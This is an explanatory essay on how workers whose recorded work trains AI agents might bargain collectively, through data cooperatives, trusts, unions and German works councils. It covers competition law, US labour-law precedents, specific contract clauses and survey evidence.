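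Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti took a more favourable view of individual ownership in a 2020 paper. They treat data as non-rival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same data at once. They argue that a firm that owns its customers' data may hoard it for fear of being overtaken by a competitor, whereas consumers who own their data would sell it to many firms and hold back what they want to keep private. In the paper's simulations, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome, and a ban on sharing data does much worse.

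In the economic model, the sellers are consumers, whose data don't compete with their labour. A shopper loses nothing at work when a second supermarket learns what she buys, but when a second insurer gets an agent trained on the claims handler's recordings, she may lose a potential employer, which weakens her in wage talks with the first insurer. Wide sharing may still be best for the economy, but she would need a share of the gains to be better off.

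A firm that keeps its recordings to itself can even help its workers, by keeping the agent away from other employers. The firm may also have its own reasons to keep them. *Economic Sovereignty and the Question of Post-Deployment Training* (2026), from the British research institute IFOW, describes workplace know-how as a strategic asset that underpins a firm's competitiveness. An insurer that depends on its methods for pricing and settling claims may refuse a developer's offer for its recordings, though one close to bankruptcy probably won't.

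Group ownership also has a limit when there is more than one firm. Suppose the handlers at each of three insurers form their own group, and a developer can train an equally good agent on any one group's recordings. The three groups are in the same position as the three interchangeable workers. The first to sell may do well, but its sale weakens the position of handlers at the other two, and if all three offer their recordings, competition drives the price towards zero. To prevent this, a group has to include most of the people whose recordings could replace its own, even if they work for different employers.

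## Data cooperatives and data trusts

To bargain as one group, claims handlers at different insurers need a body that can hold their recordings, or the rights to them, and negotiate with AI developers. This body could be a data cooperative, a data trust or a licensing collective.

### Cooperatives, trusts and licensing collectives

A data cooperative belongs to the people whose data it holds, and it licenses that data on their behalf. In a data trust, a trustee manages the data for the beneficiaries and, as *Terms of Care* (2026) explains, must act in their best interests. A licensing collective has the narrower role of selling standard licences for rights holders who authorise it and passing on the fees. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency offers such a licence for training AI on published text, according to datalicenses.pages.dev, an unofficial catalogue.

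| | Cooperative | Trust | Licensing collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members, usually with one vote each | The trustee, within the trust's terms | The collective, within the authority each owner gives it |
| Who gets the money | Members, after costs | Whoever the terms name | The owners of the rights |
| Who may leave | Any member, usually after notice | Depends on the terms | Any owner, though existing licences may continue |

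A licensing collective would do little for the claims handler, because it would pay her employer, which owns the copyright in her letters. A trust would spare her from studying licence terms, but she usually couldn't vote the trustee out. *Terms of Care* reports a concern that trusts may reinforce power inequalities where data protection authorities lack resources.

One answer is to let people switch between trusts. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people should be able to choose among many trusts with different terms. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) argues that a trust that keeps breaking its commitments will lose its members, and with them its data and bargaining power. Its proposal would also let trusts bargain together as a federation, so the staff of each insurer could keep their own rules. But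 the threat to leave is weak once a developer has trained a model on the members' data.

### How a cooperative for claims handlers would work

Suppose 500 handlers from several insurers form a cooperative and each contributes 20 hours of recordings, 10,000 hours in all. The cooperative converts the recordings to one format, removes customers' details and employers' secrets, and logs who contributed what and on what terms. Data sellers often neglect this last step. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,800 data sets in which over 70% lacked licence information.

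Setting a price is difficult because a developer wants to inspect the cooperative's recordings before paying, but could learn what it needs from the inspection and then not pay. Jia and colleagues suggest training small models on samples and using the results to predict how much the full data set would improve a large model. If the cooperative ran this test on its own computers, the developer would see the results but not the recordings.

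The test measures what the data are worth to the developer, but the developer may refuse to pay that much. If retired handlers would record similar invented claims for $100 an hour, the developer could replace the whole pool for $1 million and won't pay more than that.

The licence would then specify which models the developer may train, for how long, and whether it may pass the data on. Members also have to agree on who votes. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers build, adopts a new licence only if two-thirds of active contributors approve, according to *From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024). A claims cooperative might similarly need to limit voting to working members, because retired members could vote for the largest immediate payment without worrying about the agent's effect on wages.

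If the developer pays $1 million and running costs take $200,000, an equal split gives each member $1,600. Members could instead share 70% equally and reserve 30% for recordings of rare claims. Everyone would then get $1,120, and 40 specialists would get another $6,000 each. The other 460 members might vote this down.

Even $1,600 is less than the $2,000 a member could earn by selling 20 hours directly at the outsiders' rate. The cooperative therefore has to offer something that individuals can't, such as a ready-made collection, recordings nobody else has, or better terms on how the developer uses members' recordings.

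Those terms are hard to enforce after training because the members can't see what the developer does with its copy. The cooperative could demand audits and plant a few invented records to help detect copying. The telephone company in *Feist* exposed copying with four fictitious entries in its directory, but it lost because the listings had no copyright, so a data cooperative would also need a contract. Annual licences would help too, since a developer that broke the terms would lose access to the next year's recordings.

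### Getting the data from the employer

Most handlers have nothing to put into the pool, because the insurer holds the recordings. Ride-hailing drivers faced this problem in 2020, when Britain's App Drivers and Couriers Union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange planned a data trust for collective bargaining. Fortune (2020) reported that the trust could not work unless companies such as Uber released drivers' data in a portable format. According to TaxiPoint, the drivers planned to ask a Dutch court to order Uber to send the data directly to the trust.

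In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave drivers some help by holding that trade secrets do not justify withholding information needed to explain algorithmic decisions. When Uber failed to comply, a further ruling ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). But an explanation of why an algorithm dismissed a driver provides much less information than a data set that a trust could license.

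Six years after planning a data trust, advocates for Uber drivers were still in court over the drivers' data. *Uber drivers launch group action targeting black box pay algorithm* (van der Luit-Drummond, 2026) reports that a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange began a collective action in September 2026 for drivers in seven European countries. The foundation alleges, among other things, that Uber unlawfully trained its pay algorithm on drivers' past data. Uber rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

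Drivers have the app on their own phones and can let another program read their trip history, but the claims handler works on the insurer's laptop. European portability rights cover only some of her recordings, and a copy may contain customer details and secrets that she has no right to license.

The American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, which draft model legal rules, offer a possible solution. Massey and colleagues explain that under the institutes' principles, data are "co-generated" when someone other than the holder helped to produce them, for example through the activity that the data record. A claims handler fits this description well. Under the principles, which are not law, the contributor may have a right to access the data and move them elsewhere, and sometimes to share in the profits.

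For now, a cooperative could record members processing made-up insurance claims on their own computers, if their contracts allow outside work. It could also ask insurers to contribute recordings of real work, though the insurers would want a share of the money.

### What existing projects have achieved

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, came closest to the textbook model. With drivers' permission, its app connected to services such as Uber and DoorDash, then showed the drivers when and where they earned most. Users could become members, share in any profits and sit on the elected board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that the cooperative sold pooled data to city governments.

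By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as having ten members, being at the stage of "reflection and introspection", and facing a funding challenge. None of these accounts mentions a payout to drivers. Drivers who used the app apparently found it useful, but there is no sign that data sales brought them much income.

Worker data projects have had more success in politics. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a Colorado drivers' union that had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The researchers built a tool that estimated how much of each fare the platform kept, and 45 drivers contributed records of more than 76,000 trips over 18 months. Organisers said the results helped shape and pass a 2024 state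 law on transparency.

Forty-five drivers were enough because the union needed evidence about fares, which a modest sample can provide. A cooperative must control a large part of the supply to raise the price of training data. The Colorado project therefore gives little reason to think a small cooperative could bargain with a developer, though such a cooperative could help claims handlers show legislators how insurers use their recordings.

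Karya, the Indian non-profit, has paid far more people. According to TIME, it planned to divide resale revenue among workers by hours worked, but the workers do not own Karya as members own a cooperative. Massey and colleagues conclude that Karya holds the copyright in its databases and that workers probably have no such rights. They also note that the workers' contracts are not public. Karya's impact figures include a total for wages but not for royalties.

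Karya estimates that its work raised workers' annual incomes by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, compared with a baseline the workers reported themselves. This is a substantial gain for people who often had no income of their own, but it depends on favourable conditions. Karya sells recordings in languages that are scarce online, so buyers have few alternatives. In 2023, grants paid the salaries of all its full-time staff, and its chief executive told TIME that a shortage of clients was the main limit on growth.

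Several newer projects also pool or sell data for AI. Mozilla Data Collective, launched in November 2025, is a marketplace built around community ownership and consent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Curzon Price's *Data unions* describes the First International Data Union, which aims to keep people's chatbot data under members' control. The RadicalxChange Foundation and its partners designed a legal framework for a collection of British choir recordings.

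None of these three was set up for recordings of people's ordinary jobs, and no cooperative appears to license such recordings on any scale. Karya may be the closest, since it reported in *End of The Year 2025* that it had begun collecting the kind of first-person video developers use to train robots.

People who create data usually do worse without a cooperative. Jia and colleagues examined 73 public data deals, 16 of which disclosed amounts, totalling about $677 million. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the data, and only one of those disclosed the sum, which was $2,500.

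### The argument for bargaining over information

Vincent, Prewitt and Li make the broadest case for such organisations in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero.
2. People can earn money from producing it only if something limits that competition, such as copyright, secrecy, or the difficulty of extracting useful insights.
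3. AI makes those insights easier to extract, so the gains go increasingly to whoever has the most capital.
4. If producers bargain together through organisations they trust, they can restore a price and keep some control over how developers use their information.

Under one proposal, people in fields such as journalism and research would form joint ventures and block AI training that they have not negotiated. They would bargain over reporting and limits on use as well as money.

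The first step fits recorded work, since interchangeable workers who sell their recordings separately may get nothing. The incentive argument fits less well. A newspaper that can't sell its articles may stop investigating, but an insurer's staff will go on settling claims even if nobody pays for the recordings. They might, however, no longer be willing to explain unusual decisions or teach colleagues.

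The proposal also assumes that producers control their information. Insurers could follow its advice by pooling their own archives and negotiating a better price from developers, without paying claims handlers anything. A bargaining organisation helps workers only if the workers hold the rights to the data or control the organisation's board.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But they want regulators to protect joint ventures from competition law, and AI companies could use the same influence to oppose this protection.

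### Competition law on joint pricing

The US Sherman Act generally forbids competitors from agreeing on what to charge, but other laws exempt workers who bargain over their labour. The legality of a data cooperative could therefore depend on whether its members are selling labour or a product.

In *Columbia River Packers v. Hinton* (1942), the Supreme Court refused to treat a fishermen's union as a party to a labour dispute because its members were independent businesspeople selling fish. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that striking jockeys in Puerto Rico were protected even if they were contractors, because their dispute was over pay for their labour. Handlers who sell finished recordings to a developer look more like the fishermen. Calling passive recording "labour" would therefore be safer in an American court, though "capital" may describe it better.

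A cooperative might instead rely on *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), in which the Supreme Court declined to treat a blanket licence for millions of songs as automatically illegal. The licence gave users something no composer could offer alone, and composers remained free to sell their own licences. A cleaned and searchable collection of claims recordings could likewise give users something no individual worker could offer.

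But in Cullen, Li and Li's model, letting workers sell their data individually would undo the gain from group ownership. Music collectives can allow individual sales more safely because a radio station wants access to nearly every song, while a developer may need data from only some of the claims handlers.

Legislation could settle the matter. The Capper–Volstead Act has let American farmers market their crops jointly since 1922, and a similar law could cover data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li note that states may also be able to protect collective bargaining from federal competition law. Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain in 2015, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that the city's law was not protected because Washington state had neither clearly authorised the price-setting nor supervised it.

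An exemption could create a new monopoly, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that collective action could lead to a "labor cartel". A cooperative that represented nearly every claims handler could charge more than a small insurer could afford. In American music licensing, a federal court addresses this risk by setting the fee for the two largest collectives when the parties can't agree. The same arrangement for workflow data would turn the cooperative's property rule into a liability rule.

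EU competition law exempts collective agreements on working conditions between employers and employees, and 2022 guidelines extend similar treatment to many self-employed people who work alone. A data cooperative's licence to a developer that employs none of its members does not clearly fall into either category.

### Cheaper sellers and other substitutes

Even a lawful cooperative can't stop outsiders from selling their own data. In August 2026 Verb opened a marketplace where individuals sell personal data directly to companies, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026). PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* describes a welding apprentice in Chicago who sold recordings of his phone calls for 50 cents a minute, and a man in Los Angeles who earned $80 for filming two hours of chores. If retired claims handlers would accept the same $40 an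 hour, the most a developer would pay for the cooperative's 10,000 hours falls from $1 million to $400,000.

Sellers abroad could lower the price further. Outsourcing companies in India and the Philippines already process claims for American insurers, and their staff could record much of the same work. Organising workers across countries might narrow the difference in price. A new initiative, Data Workers United, aims to connect data workers internationally and support their labour disputes, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026). It is still far from narrowing that difference, given that Indian workers film themselves for less than $3 an hour.

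Licensing the recordings can help a developer stop needing the cooperative, because a model trained on them can generate thousands of similar claims for training its successor. The licence should therefore treat this synthetic data as derived from members' work and require payment for its use, although the cooperative would find it hard to check whether a developer had used it.

Knowledge of one company's customers and methods is the hardest for developers to replace, but it is also what employers can most easily protect as a trade secret. The cooperative can therefore sell mainly general skill, which outsiders can also supply.

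### The EU's legal category and the British proposal

The EU's Data Governance Act, in force since 2023, recognises data cooperatives made up of individuals, one-person businesses or small firms. They must aim mainly to help members exercise their rights over data and to negotiate terms before members agree to its use. A cooperative that offers these services must notify a regulator and may not use the data for its own purposes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making registration voluntary.

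The Act does not give cooperatives a right to any data, so a group of claims handlers could qualify as one and still have no right to the insurer's recordings. The Act also excludes services that combine or transform data and license the result without connecting the original holders to buyers. A cooperative that combined its members' data and sold it as one cleaned collection might therefore fall outside the category, though it could still operate.

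The British institute IFOW starts from the value of workplace know-how, which it calls a strategic asset for firms, rather than from the form of the organisation. Its *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) argues that the government should treat this know-how as a national asset too. Many standard software contracts let suppliers train AI on how a firm's staff use the software, and IFOW found that most British firms don't know this is happening. A multinational consumer goods company told IFOW that handing over such data would be an "existential threat" to its business.

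IFOW wants firms to negotiate stronger contracts, workers to have a say through their representatives in how AI companies use their work, and the government to study the risks. It does not propose a detailed legal scheme or say who should own the know-how. Its main concern is that the value goes to American technology companies, and an insurer could address that by keeping all the recordings for itself.

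The claims handler might still benefit from a better contract that stopped the insurer's software supplier from learning her methods and renting them to competitors. She would then keep the outside offers whose loss cost her $1,000 a month in the earlier example, though her own employer could go on training its agent on her work.

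## Collective bargaining and works councils

A union avoids two of the problems that would hold back a data cooperative. It doesn't need to possess the insurer's recordings, because it can bargain over how the insurer makes and uses them. Competition law also exempts its agreements on pay and working conditions. And because the union represents every claims handler in its bargaining unit, nobody can undercut the others by selling alone. This was the advantage of group ownership in Cullen, Li and Li's model. But a union doesn't own the recordings either, so its gains depend on which decisions the employer must discuss and what the employer loses by refusing.

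### The American duty to bargain

Once most workers in a unit have chosen a union, the National Labor Relations Act requires the employer to bargain with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". These are the mandatory subjects of bargaining, and the employer may not change them before bargaining. It may refuse to discuss other matters, such as its advertising budget.

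Good faith doesn't require agreement, so if talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may put its final offer into effect. A union that objects to a new screen recorder therefore gets a delay, some information and a chance to strike, but no veto. A clause already in the contract gives workers much stronger protection, because the employer generally can't change it before the contract expires unless the union agrees. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, such a clause protects the workers with a property rule for a few years.

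### Whether AI training is a mandatory subject

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, does not appear to have ruled on whether an employer must bargain before training AI on workers' records. The nearest precedents concern monitoring and replacement.

In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the US National Labor Relations Board held that an employer must bargain before installing hidden cameras. Software that records every click is at least as intrusive. In the Jackson Lewis podcast *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), Marvin Kaplan said that unionised employers must bargain over how they use monitoring data as well as whether they collect it. Kaplan is a former chairman of the Board who now works for a law firm that represents employers. His example was discipline, but AI training is also a use of the data.

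Two Supreme Court cases govern whether an employer must bargain before replacing unionised workers. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor to save money. The Court held that it should have bargained first, since the same work continued at a lower labour cost. An insurer that replaces claims handlers with an AI agent to cut its wage bill is in much the same position. But in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court let a cleaning company end an unprofitable contract and dismiss the staff without bargaining over that decision. The insurer might argue that an agent that settles claims at midnight likewise changes its business, rather than doing the same work for less money.

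The few rulings on automation mostly favour unions. In two early cases, the Board required employers to bargain before replacing printing workers with machines. After 1981, a federal appeals court ruled against a cinema chain that had dismissed its projectionists. The chain claimed that new projectors had made them unnecessary, but it had installed the projectors years before, so the court concluded that it had dismissed them to cut labour costs.

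Selling the recordings is the hardest decision for a union to force the insurer to bargain over. The insurer would say that selling a copy changes nobody's hours, pay or duties. The union could reply that the sale exposes private messages and makes its members' jobs less secure, but no ruling clearly supports that argument. Under current law, recording is very probably a mandatory subject of bargaining, training an agent to replace staff probably is, and a sale may not be.

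A union can also give up its right to bargain. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which reserves certain decisions for the employer. The labour law blog OnLabor (2024) describes a 2024 ruling under which such a clause waives the right to bargain only if the waiver is "clear and unmistakable". Kaplan warned employers not to assume that a general clause passes this test for AI. The Board now has a Republican majority that may reconsider several earlier rulings, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, and some unions have avoided test cases for fear of setting a bad precedent.

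### What a union may demand to know

An employer must give the union information that is relevant to bargaining. A union can easily show relevance when the information concerns its members' own working conditions, so the claims handlers' union could ask what the recorder captures, which agents the insurer has trained on the files and what those agents will do. The union would have to explain why it needed anything else, such as the developer's contract.

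Confidentiality can limit what an employer must give a union. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to withhold an aptitude test and the scores of employees who had not agreed to their release. An insurer could similarly object to handing over customers' files or its $3,000 payment limit, but it would normally have to offer a compromise, such as letting the union inspect them in confidence.

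While bargaining with a hospital in the Ascension group, a union of nurses in Michigan tried to use this right to get documents about Project Nightingale, which put patients' records on Google's systems so that AI could recommend changes to their care. The request led to a legal dispute, according to OnLabor.

### If the employer refuses

The union can file a charge with the Board. If the employer changed working conditions unlawfully, the Board can order it to reverse the change and compensate the workers. In *Fibreboard*, the Supreme Court upheld an order to rehire the maintenance staff with back pay. Fully reversing the introduction of a claims agent would mean deleting it, but it is unclear whether the Board would order that.

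Employers now risk less by refusing to bargain with a newly certified union. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the Board declined to award damages for such a refusal, partly because damages would in effect impose an agreement, which the Board has no power to do. It can order the employer to start bargaining and to post a notice of workers' rights. Boyle (2026), in *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, adds that the understaffed agency has made complaints harder to file. An insurer could finish training its AI agent while the case was pending.

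A strike may be faster, though most union contracts forbid strikes while in force. US employers may permanently replace workers who strike for better terms, but not those who strike over the employer's unlawful conduct. A trained agent also weakens the threat of a strike, because the insurer can keep settling claims while its staff are on strike.

### Workers without a union

Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and employers have no duty to bargain with the rest. The National Labor Relations Act still protects employees who protest together, as Meta's staff did, but their employer can ignore their demands.

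A sympathetic employer can't easily fill the gap by setting up its own staff committee. The Act forbids employers to dominate or support an organisation that deals with them over working conditions. Congress wrote this rule to stop sham unions, but it also makes a German-style works council hard to create in a non-union American company.

Supervisors and independent contractors have no bargaining rights under the US National Labor Relations Act. Outside the US, creative workers who move between projects can be in a similar position. *AI for Creative Workers*, by Britain's union federation, the TUC, says that many work in sectors with no statutory right to union representation. It calls for AI developers to obtain workers' consent and pay them.

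People whose whole job is to train AI have had particular difficulty organising. The Communications Workers of America says confidentiality agreements can make them afraid to do so. The union's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Thirty-six per cent thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

### Clauses on recording

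Unions have sought more AI terms in contracts because federal oversight is weak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). Limits on recording are much older than today's AI, and some are strict. The Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS bars it from filming drivers with driver-facing cameras. A similar ban on screen recording would keep the claims handler's screen out of the training data, but the insurer would still have her letters.

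Aviation has a more flexible arrangement. Airlines analyse data from ordinary flights to find hazards, but agreements with pilots' unions normally keep names off the records. Only a gatekeeper, often a union representative, can identify the crew and ask what happened. An insurer could study claims the same way without showing managers who had hesitated over a payment. This protects people from discipline, but an AI agent could still learn from everyone's records. In the Spirit Airlines sale, the flight attendants' union likewise won privacy terms but not control over AI training.

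Call-centre workers have bargained over technology for decades. In 1980 AT&T agreed to give the Communications Workers of America six months' notice of major technological changes and to discuss them in joint committees. AT&T went on automating operators' work, but the union had time to negotiate transfers and retraining.

### Clauses on training and sale

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to DLA Piper (2023). The resulting agreement settled how studios may use AI in writing but left open whether they may train AI on scripts. The guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

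The 2026 agreement, which the Writers Guild of America (2026) has published, goes slightly further. If a studio licenses scripts for AI training, it must notify the guild in writing and, on request, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". This duty applies only if:

- the buyer is not affiliated with the studio;
- the studio receives compensation;
- the AI system is commercially available to the public.

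A studio that trains its own model does not have to give notice under this clause. The agreement separately provides for meetings at least twice a year, at the guild's request, about how companies use generative AI.

Under the same clause, the claims handler's union would learn of a sale to the developer of a public chatbot, but not of the insurer's own agent, and perhaps not of a sale to a company that builds private agents for insurers. Even when the clause applied, the insurer could attend the meeting and still refuse to pay.

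RedShark News (2026) suggests that the writers gave up stronger AI terms in return for health plan funding. The Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026) puts the extra health contributions at $321 million over four years. Whether or not the trade was explicit, payment for AI training competes with members' other demands. A claims handler with a sick child might also choose health insurance over a royalty.

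The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, accepted almost the same notice clause in its 2026 agreement but has much stronger rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio that transfers a replica generally remains responsible for how the buyer uses it. The studio is released only if the buyer promises in writing to follow the union's rules and the union approves the buyer's finances. This addresses the weakness of ordinary data contracts, which don't bind later holders. If the insurer remained liable for every later use of the handler's recordings, it would choose its buyers more carefully.

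*Le Monde* passes 25% of its AI licensing income to its journalists under an agreement with their unions. French law helped, because it entitles journalists to part of what online platforms pay publishers for their articles. American claims handlers have no such right, so their union would have to win a share through bargaining alone.

### Clauses on replacement

Under the writers' 2023 agreement, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated script to rework must pay her as though she had started from scratch. Such a clause would have protected the academic editor in De Stefano's example, whose fee fell when she began correcting an AI system. It would give the claims handler full pay for each settlement she checked.

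The actors' agreement restricts "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look human but depict no identifiable person. Producers say they do not intend to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", and they must notify the union and bargain before using one. If they break these promises, an arbitrator can award more than the wages a human actor would have earned. If the award were limited to those wages, a producer would owe no more for breaking the rule than for following it. The union expects the terms to confine synthetics to a few cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, but the parties could still disagree about what counts as "significant".

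Studios also cannot use an actor's replica during a strike if they need her consent for that use and she could have refused to do the work. Video game performers won a similar protection in 2025, after a strike that lasted nearly a year. In the earlier wage formula, banning the insurer from using the agent during a strike lowers *a*, the insurer's fallback, when that fallback matters most. The insurer could still use the agent at other times.

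Other unions have concentrated on notice, severance or bans. Microsoft promised unionised staff at its ZeniMax game studios that it would notify them of AI that might affect their work, and bargain on request. The Communications Workers of America has since accused Microsoft of including more than 400 unionised studio employees in mass layoffs without negotiating, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*. Las Vegas casino workers won $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. East Coast dockworkers secured a ban on fully automated equipment.

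The table estimates what such clauses would be worth to the claims handler. It assumes that an agent trained on recordings lowers her monthly pay from $8,000 to $6,500, while one built without them would lower it only to $7,500. She has worked for the insurer for twelve years, and each buyer pays $5,000 for her part of the archive.

| Clause | Model | Value to the claims handler |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a sale and a meeting | Writers and actors, 2026 | Nothing certain |
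| 60 days' notice of new technology | Journalists at Politico | Up to $3,000, from two more months at her old pay |
| No screen recording | UPS drivers | Up to $1,000 a month |
| No use in a strike of an agent trained on her work | Actors | Up to $1,000 a month, if a strike is a credible threat |
| 25% of income from sales | *Le Monde* | $1,250 for each buyer |
| Severance for each year of service | Las Vegas casino workers | $24,000 if the agent replaces her |

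### Whether the clauses work

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 US union members with the polling company YouGov in January and February 2025. He asked whether their contracts covered electronic monitoring and automated management, but not whether they covered AI training.

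Thirty-eight per cent reported at least one such clause, and 42% didn't know. Among those who could answer, about two-thirds therefore had one. Most clauses were modest:

- 23% of members reported a right to notice;
- 18% reported a right to an explanation of how the employer would use the data;
- 12% reported a right to correct the data.

At least one protective clause appeared in 51% of members' reports about contracts from 2021 or earlier, compared with 36% of reports about contracts from 2024 or 2025. Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause, as were members whose union had invited them to bargaining sessions.

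The survey also asked members to rate, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they understood tracking tools and had meaningful input into technology at work. In the appendix from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), each additional clause was associated with an increase of 0.15 to 0.21 points in understanding and 0.21 to 0.31 points in input. Three additional clauses would therefore be associated with an increase of less than one point on either measure.

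Hertel-Fernandez notes that these correlations don't prove that the clauses caused the difference. People who follow their union closely may know more about both the contract and the technology. Limits on data collection, the type of clause closest to a ban on recording, had no clear link with understanding or influence. The survey is evidence that clauses can inform people, but it doesn't test whether the clauses protect wages or jobs.

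Research in call centres offers more direct evidence on working conditions. Sean O'Brady and Virginia Doellgast found less emotional exhaustion among workers whose unions had more influence over performance monitoring, though this too is a correlation.

A 2025 arbitration at the news company Politico shows that a union can enforce an AI clause. The contract required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced technology that would substantially affect journalists' jobs. It also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico had published live AI summaries of political events and given subscribers a tool that generated reports. The arbitrator found that it had broken the contract. But the decision came more than a year after the first summaries appeared. In that time, an insurer could have recorded a full year of its employees' claims work.

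### What a German works council can block

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which is separate from a union. About two-fifths of private-sector employees have one. The council has a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer may not introduce such a device without the council's agreement.

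Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this right to any device that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. In 2024 it held that a shop's headset system qualified because managers could listen to conversations, even though the system recorded nothing. A recorder like Meta's would qualify too, even if the employer promised to use it only for AI training.

However, the right has gaps. Also in 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer couldn't see what they typed, so it had no means of monitoring them. An insurer that trains an agent on anonymous old letters could make a similar argument. The council would have a better case if the software analysed identifiable people's work, even if the insurer already had the files.

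If the two sides can't agree, they follow these steps:

1. Either side can call a conciliation committee, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. A court appoints the chair if they can't agree on one.
2. The committee votes without the chair. If it ties, it discusses the matter again and the chair votes too.
3. The majority's decision takes the place of an agreement. Either side can challenge it in court, but only on limited grounds.

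The recorder must stay off in the meantime, and the council can seek an injunction if the employer turns it on. The employer pays for the committee and, since 2021, for an expert when the council must assess an AI system. American unions usually have to find their own expert, and their employers can act alone after a deadlock. But a German council has no permanent veto, because the committee may approve the recorder with conditions, such as deleting private messages or barring its use in appraisals.

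### Whether a council can win pay for data

The right over monitoring exists to protect employees' privacy and personality, so the committee can't order an insurer to pay for recordings as a condition of approving them. Councils also generally can't make agreements on pay that unions and employers normally settle. German insurers have an industry-wide pay agreement, so a fee for training data would be a matter for the union, which, unlike a council, can strike over it once the current agreement expires.

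A council still has two indirect routes. If the insurer volunteers a bonus for recorded work, the council can help decide how to divide it, but not how large it is. The council can also offer to approve the recorder quickly in return for money or job guarantees, and an employer in a hurry may accept.

A works council has more power over compensation when people lose their jobs. In companies with more than 20 employees, it can demand a social plan for major changes such as mass redundancies, and the conciliation committee can impose one. A common starting point is half a month's pay for each year of service, so a claims handler earning €50,000 a year would get €25,000 after twelve years. The council can make it more expensive for the insurer to replace her, but can't prevent it.

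### What councils do to automation and wages

Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes studied German workplaces in 2016. Those with works councils generally used less digital technology, but councils appeared to encourage it where many people did physically demanding work. This makes sense if councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain and are warier of those that threaten jobs. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, by contrast, found that workplaces across Europe with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology.

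Workplaces with councils also tend to pay more, but they are larger and more profitable, which accounts for some of the difference. In 2022, Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the evidence on co-determination, including workers' seats on company boards. They concluded that its effects on wages, employment and company performance were mostly zero or slightly positive. Co-determination therefore seems unlikely to harm a firm much or to raise its workers' pay by much. These studies all predate AI agents that learn from recorded work.

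The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses Deutsche Telekom as a case study to argue that worker power encourages AI that complements people's skills. In 2007, however, a strike of almost six weeks failed to stop the company from moving about 50,000 employees into subsidiaries with longer hours and lower pay.

### Proposals to strengthen bargaining

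On 30 November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank close to the unions, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the main union federation's technology institute and two other groups. The plan argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them act on that knowledge. It calls on Congress to pass bills such as the PRO Act. A related Economic Policy Institute paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also calls for wider bargaining rights for public employees and a ban on the worst uses of AI.

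The PRO Act would fine employers that violate workers' rights, forbid them to replace strikers permanently and classify more contractors as employees. If a new union and an employer couldn't agree on a first contract, arbitrators would write one. Arbitration may matter most for recorded work, because Bloomberg Law has estimated that a first contract takes 465 days on average, longer than the year the insurer spends recording the handler. But the bill would not settle whether AI training is a mandatory subject of bargaining. Congress could settle that by adding a sentence, which would help existing unions immediately.

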